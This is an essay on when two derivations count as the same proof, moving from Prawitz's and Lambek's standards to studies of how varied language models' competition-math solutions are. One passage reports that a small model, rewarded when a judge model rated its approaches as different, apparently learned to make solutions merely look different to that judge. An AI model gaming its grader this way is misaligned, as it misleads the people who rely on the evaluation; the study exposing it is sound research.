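Multiplying out the brackets in a different order would not give a third proof of the theorem. To say that someone has two proofs, we need a standard for when two derivations count as the same proof. The logicians Dag Prawitz and Joachim Lambek each proposed one at about the same time, and Došen's *Identity of Proofs Based on Normalization and Generality* compares them.

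Prawitz's standard is based on removing detours. Suppose a derivation establishes that the bakery is open, combines this with the fact that it is Monday to get "The bakery is open and it is Monday", and then infers from this that the bakery is open. The last two steps are a detour that adds nothing, and logicians call removing such detours normalization. According to Prawitz, two derivations represent the same proof if and only if removing or adding such detours can turn one into the other.

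Lambek's standard compares derivations by their generality. To generalize a derivation, we keep the rules it uses and give its letters different names wherever those rules allow. Two derivations represent the same proof if their most general versions have the same premises and conclusion, apart from the choice of letters.

Two natural-deduction proofs of "if A then (if A then A)" can both assume A twice and differ only in which assumption they use.

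| Line | Statement | First proof | Second proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Assumption | Assumption |
| 2 | A | Assumption | Assumption |
| 3 | If A then A | Ends the assumption on line 2, taking A from line 1 | Ends the assumption on line 2, taking A from line 2 |
| 4 | If A then (if A then A) | Ends the assumption on line 1 | Ends the assumption on line 1 |

The first proof never uses line 2, so replacing that line with any other statement B gives a proof of "if A then (if B then A)", for example "If the bakery is open, then if it is Monday, the bakery is open". The same replacement in the second proof gives "if A then (if B then B)", or "If the bakery is open, then if it is Monday, it is Monday". Because they generalise differently, the two proofs are different by Lambek's standard. They are also different by Prawitz's, because they are not identical and neither contains a detour to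 remove.

One conclusion can therefore rest on derivations that establish different general facts, and you cannot tell from the conclusion which fact was established. Comparing when the general facts are true does not help either, because both are true whatever A and B stand for, so they are logically equivalent. To detect the difference, someone has to look at the derivation or ask its author to generalise.

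#### Where the standards conflict

The two standards agree only in small parts of logic. Suppose one person proves "if A then A" once and writes it down twice, to get "(if A then A) and (if A then A)". Another person proves each half separately. For Prawitz these are the same proof, because normalization turns the first into the second. For Lambek they are different, because only the second generalises to "(if A then A) and (if B then B)". Došen remarks that it might seem strange to identify two derivations when one can be generalised in a way the other cannot. Pistone (2021), in *A New Conjecture about Identity of Proofs*, also notes that standards of the two kinds can conflict, and proposes another standard, based on the idea that a logical argument works the same way whatever its letters stand for.

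Solomon Feferman raised a different objection to Prawitz's standard. A derivation may prove that something holds for every number and then apply this to a particular number. Normalization removes the general statement and leaves a direct proof about that number, although the original derivation contained more information. Prawitz replied that a proof is the product of applying certain operations to reach an end result, not a collection of sentences.

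Feferman's point matters for the two-squares theorem. The second proof relies on a general fact about norms. If someone wrote that proof out formally and removed every detour, the result might be a calculation with a, b, c and d similar to the first proof. Prawitz's standard may suit the question of what a proof establishes, but it discards general results that, on Avigad's account, help a reader prove something new.

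#### The difficulty in classical logic

Prawitz's standard works fairly well in intuitionistic logic, which omits the law of excluded middle. One odd consequence there, which Došen credits to André Joyal, is that any two derivations of a contradiction from the same premises count as the same proof. In classical logic, this is true of any two derivations with the same premises and conclusion.

Classical logicians treat A and "not not A" as interchangeable. Suppose this means that converting a proof of either one into a proof of the other and back returns the original proof. Then each proof of A corresponds to exactly one proof of "not not A", which amounts to a derivation of a contradiction from "not A". All of those derivations count as the same, so all proofs of A from the same premises do too. The two proofs of "if A then (if A then A)" would then be one proof, and no formula could be proved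 in two different ways.

Došen shows that weaker assumptions about "not not A" or excluded middle lead to the same collapse. Lambek's standard avoids it, though "and" and "or" then lose some properties they have in intuitionistic logic. When Došen wrote, nobody had extended Lambek's standard beyond the logic of "and", "or", "if" and "not", so it could not handle theorems about all numbers. He concedes that comparing two proofs of Pythagoras's theorem by either standard looks hopeless, though perhaps only because the formal versions would be so long.

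#### From the same proof to the same proposition

Došen also suggests using sameness of proofs to decide when two sentences express the same proposition, which philosophers usually try to settle by comparing possible worlds, structure or subject matter. On his proposal, they do if and only if there is a proof of each from the other, and following one proof and then the other amounts to doing nothing. "A and B" and "B and A" meet this condition because swapping the halves twice restores the original order. "A and A" and A fail it. To get from "A and A" to A, we keep one half, say the first, and to get back, we write that half twice. The result has the same wording, but its second half now comes from the original first half, so this is not the same as leaving the sentence alone.

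Anyone who adopts this proposal must decide which derivations are the same before deciding which sentences have the same content. They therefore cannot treat a different derivation as only a different way of reaching content that was already fixed.

### Sorting models' solutions by method

Neither standard is practical for solutions written by language models, so researchers use a looser one and ask people or other models whether two solutions use the same technique. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues do this in *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) with ProofRank, a benchmark of 382 competition problems with definite final answers. A solution counts as correct only if a judge model decides that its final answer is right and its argument is complete. The judge's verdict was right for 93.5% of a sample of 200 solutions.

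To measure diversity, the researchers take four solutions from each model to the same problem and discard the incorrect ones. The judge model writes a short summary of each remaining solution, and then sorts the summaries from all the models into clusters by technique. For each model, the researchers compute the entropy

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

where p₁ is the share of the model's correct solutions in the first cluster, p₂ the share in the second, and so on. Suppose three of a model's solutions to a geometry problem use coordinates and one uses similar triangles. With natural logarithms, H = −(0.75 log 0.75 + 0.25 log 0.25), which is about 0.56. Four solutions in one cluster give 0, an even split between two clusters gives 0.69, and four different techniques give 1.39. A model with only one correct solution also gets 0, so the measure depends partly on how reliably a model solves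 the problem. The researchers apply it to the 119 problems for which they found at least three human techniques.

They also test "adaptivity", whether a model can follow a requested method. They took 445 techniques from human solutions to 237 of the problems and told each model which technique to use. An attempt succeeds only if the solution is correct and actually relies on the technique. For both measures, the researchers compare models in pairs and convert the results into ratings. A model rated 200 points above another should come out ahead about 62% of the time, counting a tie as half a win.

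| Model | Diversity | Adaptivity | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1135 | 1619 | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1236 | 1484 | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1246 | 1431 | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1287 | 1264 | 60.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1311 | 1049 | 47.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1094 | 1025 | 29.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol tends to solve a problem the same way each time, ranking tenth of the 13 main models for diversity, but it ranks first for adaptivity, the ability to use a method someone else has chosen. DeepSeek-V3.2 varies its methods most but is below average at using a requested method. Part of this contrast reflects accuracy, because a failed solution cannot count as following a method.

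Petrov and colleagues also asked models for several distinct methods in a single response. The average number of distinct methods per problem rose from 1.78 to 2.39, while accuracy fell by a median of 11 percentage points. Models' rankings by variety when asked had almost no correlation with their rankings by default variety (0.07), but closely matched their rankings for adaptivity (0.90). The variety in a model's ordinary solutions is therefore a poor guide to how many methods it can use.

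On average, 24% of the correct model solutions fell outside every cluster of human solutions (14% to 32%, depending on the model), and 31% of the human solutions matched no model solution. In geometry, models often used coordinates, complex numbers or trigonometry instead of the usual diagrams, and in number theory they used obscure results from the literature. The researchers warn that these figures don't show that the models invented new mathematics, because their collection of human solutions is incomplete.

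All these figures depend on how finely the judge sorts solutions. The researchers accept that there may be several reasonable ways to cluster the same set. When they had the judge sort smaller selections of the human and model solutions, the new clusters agreed with the original ones on about 89% of pairs. For the remaining 11% or so, whether two solutions counted as the same method depended on which other solutions were present. Researchers face the same difficulty when they study algorithms inside networks, where some count the Clock and the Pizza as two algorithms and others count them as one.

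#### Different strategies or different wording

Comparing the texts directly is a simpler way to measure variety, but it can give badly misleading results. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) define two approaches as different if they use different mathematical tools, set up the problem differently or take a different viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of pure geometry. They asked 17 people to label 80 pairs of correct solutions, with two people judging each pair. The two judges agreed on 64 pairs (80%). GPT-5.2 matched the final human labels on 85% of pairs, and contradicted the judges on only two of the 64 they had agreed on.

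The researchers then checked two common measures of diversity, one based on shared word sequences and the other on numerical summaries of meaning. In one example, two solutions used the discriminant of a quadratic equation but handled the algebra differently, while a third used another method but looked much like one of them. Both measures wrongly rated the two discriminant solutions as more diverse than the pair that looked alike. Small local edits, such as rewriting y = mx + b as mx − y + b = 0, were enough to put solutions with the same approach further apart on these measures than solutions with different approaches.

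Rewarding a model for varied text does not necessarily make it use more approaches. Lee and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with rewards for correct answers. Its accuracy on one test rose from 15% to 28%, but the average number of approaches among 16 correct solutions fell from 2.30 to 1.79. When they also rewarded varied text, the model reached similar accuracy but averaged 1.52 approaches. The text became more varied during much of that training, but over 80% of the increase came from greater variation among solutions that used the same approach.

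The researchers then rewarded the model when another model judged its approaches to be different. A second judge, not used in training, found only 1.43 approaches. The model had apparently learned to make its solutions look different to the first judge.

#### Counting strategies against a human collection

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared models' solutions with those people had posted on the website Art of Problem Solving. They chose 80 problems from American high-school contests and sorted the posted solutions into 217 strategies. They asked four models to solve each problem once and, separately, in as many distinct ways as possible.

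| Model | Right answers when asked for one solution | Valid strategies when asked for several | Of the 217 human strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 184 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.8% | 152 | 128 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 151 | 130 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 110 | 100 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the models are much better at finding answers than at finding different ways to reach them. The gap was largest in geometry, where Claude found only 16 of 53 human strategies. Two more runs on 20 of the problems each helped less than the run before. After three runs, the best model, Gemini, had found only 39 of the 55 human strategies for those problems.

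However, the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, because each model answered alone while the 217 human strategies came from many people. Together, the four models found 175 of the human strategies and 50 others, for a total of 225, slightly more than the human collection. Testing whether a model is less flexible than a person would require asking individual people for as many solutions as they can think of.

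One problem shows how much the counts depend on judgement. A child has two red, three blue and four green cubes and builds a tower of eight, leaving one cube out. How many different towers are possible? One strategy uses the fact that each tower determines the colour of the missing cube, so there are as many towers as ways to stack all nine, which is 9!/(2! × 3! × 4!) = 1,260. A second splits the towers by the colour of the missing cube and adds 280, 420 and 560. GPT-5.4 started instead from all 3⁸ colourings and subtracted those that used too many cubes of some colour. This solution was coded in the same family as the second, although many mathematicians would call it a different method.

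### Several routes, or several memories

A model that solves the tower problem in both of the first two ways may have a flexible grasp of the possible towers that lets it count them in more than one way, or it may have learned both solutions from the website. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the problems and the posted solutions may have been in the models' training data. If the model only recalls the solutions, the second adds little evidence that it understands the problem, just as adding a second column to the table LOOK-UP uses to find falling distances would not make it understand falling objects any better.

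Models are less likely to have recalled the 50 strategies outside the human collection, but those strategies might appear in a textbook or on another website. Models could also use recall to meet ProofRank's requests for a particular technique, because the techniques came from public solutions. New problems would reduce this risk, though a model could still recognise a familiar type of problem and recall the usual methods for it.

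A better test would change the problem so that one route fails. If the tower has seven cubes instead of eight, two cubes remain. When they have different colours, they can go on top in either order, so the shortcut, which counts stacks of nine, counts that tower twice. It still gives 1,260, but the right answer is 805. Splitting the towers by the colours of the missing cubes still works, with six cases instead of three. A model that understood why the shortcut works should be able to predict that it will fail here and explain why. One that had memorised both solutions might apply either of them to the new problem.

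The tester could also ask how the two routes fit together. The 280 towers that leave out a red cube in the second solution correspond to the stacks of nine with a red cube on top in the first, which make up two ninths of 1,260. Similarly, the tester could ask someone who knows both proofs of the two-squares theorem where ac − bd appears in the proof about norms. A model that had only memorized the two solutions separately would not already have these connections, although it could work them out when asked. If it does, it has at least treated the two derivations as being about the same thing, which is closer to shared content than reaching the same answer twice.

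The test can also require the system to generalise the proofs. There are two proofs of "if A then (if A then A)", and a system that can only repeat them will not know which one still works when the second A is replaced with B. A system that correctly generalises each proof evidently knows which assumption that proof depends on.

### A single route

A model that always uses the same method may still understand the result. GPT-5.6 Sol seldom varies its approach unprompted but does well when asked to use another. Similarly, a mathematician with a short proof has little reason to look for a longer one, and many problems have only one sensible solution. The training results also suggest this. Rewards for right answers made a small model both more accurate and less varied, perhaps because it settled on the methods that worked best for it.

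A model's failure to use another method on request is more informative, but it has several possible explanations. A student who cannot prove a geometrical theorem with complex numbers may understand the theorem but not know complex numbers. A tester should therefore first check that the model can use the requested method on other problems. If it can, and it also fails to extend its usual method to a slightly altered problem, it is reasonable to suspect that the model knows little more than a procedure for getting the answer.

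### Two systems that agree

A passer-by sees that a bakery's lamp is dark, and a neighbour remembers that it is Monday. Both conclude that the bakery is closed, and nobody would normally say that they believe different things. Both will buy their bread elsewhere, and both will change their minds if they see a customer come out with a warm loaf. Their derivations matter only in some cases, such as when they hear that the bulb has blown, because the passer-by then has no reason to think the bakery is closed but the neighbour still does.

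On most theories of content, this is enough for them to share a belief. An inferentialist, who counts what a sentence follows from as part of its meaning, could agree, as long as each would recognise the other's reason as a good one. The same standard can apply to a person and a model. They can reach the conclusion in different ways, but they should draw mostly the same consequences from it and give it up in mostly the same circumstances.

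Agreement by different routes is good evidence that a conclusion is true, because different methods tend to go wrong in different places. Lee and colleagues gave three models, two of them small, a fixed number of attempts at each problem and varied only how many approaches the attempts covered. Choosing among the answers, for instance by majority vote, worked better when the attempts covered more approaches. This advantage shrinks if the routes share a mistaken premise, as they might if two models had learned it from the same text.

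Two systems can agree on a sentence and mean different things by it. Suppose a model and a student both accept the theorem that the product of two sums of two squares is itself a sum of two squares. The model relies on the proof about norms and reads "sum of two squares" in Avigad's way, which allows 0². The student has multiplied out the brackets and assumes that both squared numbers must be positive. On her reading the theorem is false, because 2 = 1² + 1², but 2 × 2 = 4, which is 2² + 0² and not a sum of two positive squares. Her algebra doesn't reveal the problem, because ac − bd just comes out as 0. A grader who took the phrase in the usual sense would find nothing wrong with either proof, but asking the model and the student whether 4 is a sum of two squares would reveal the difference.
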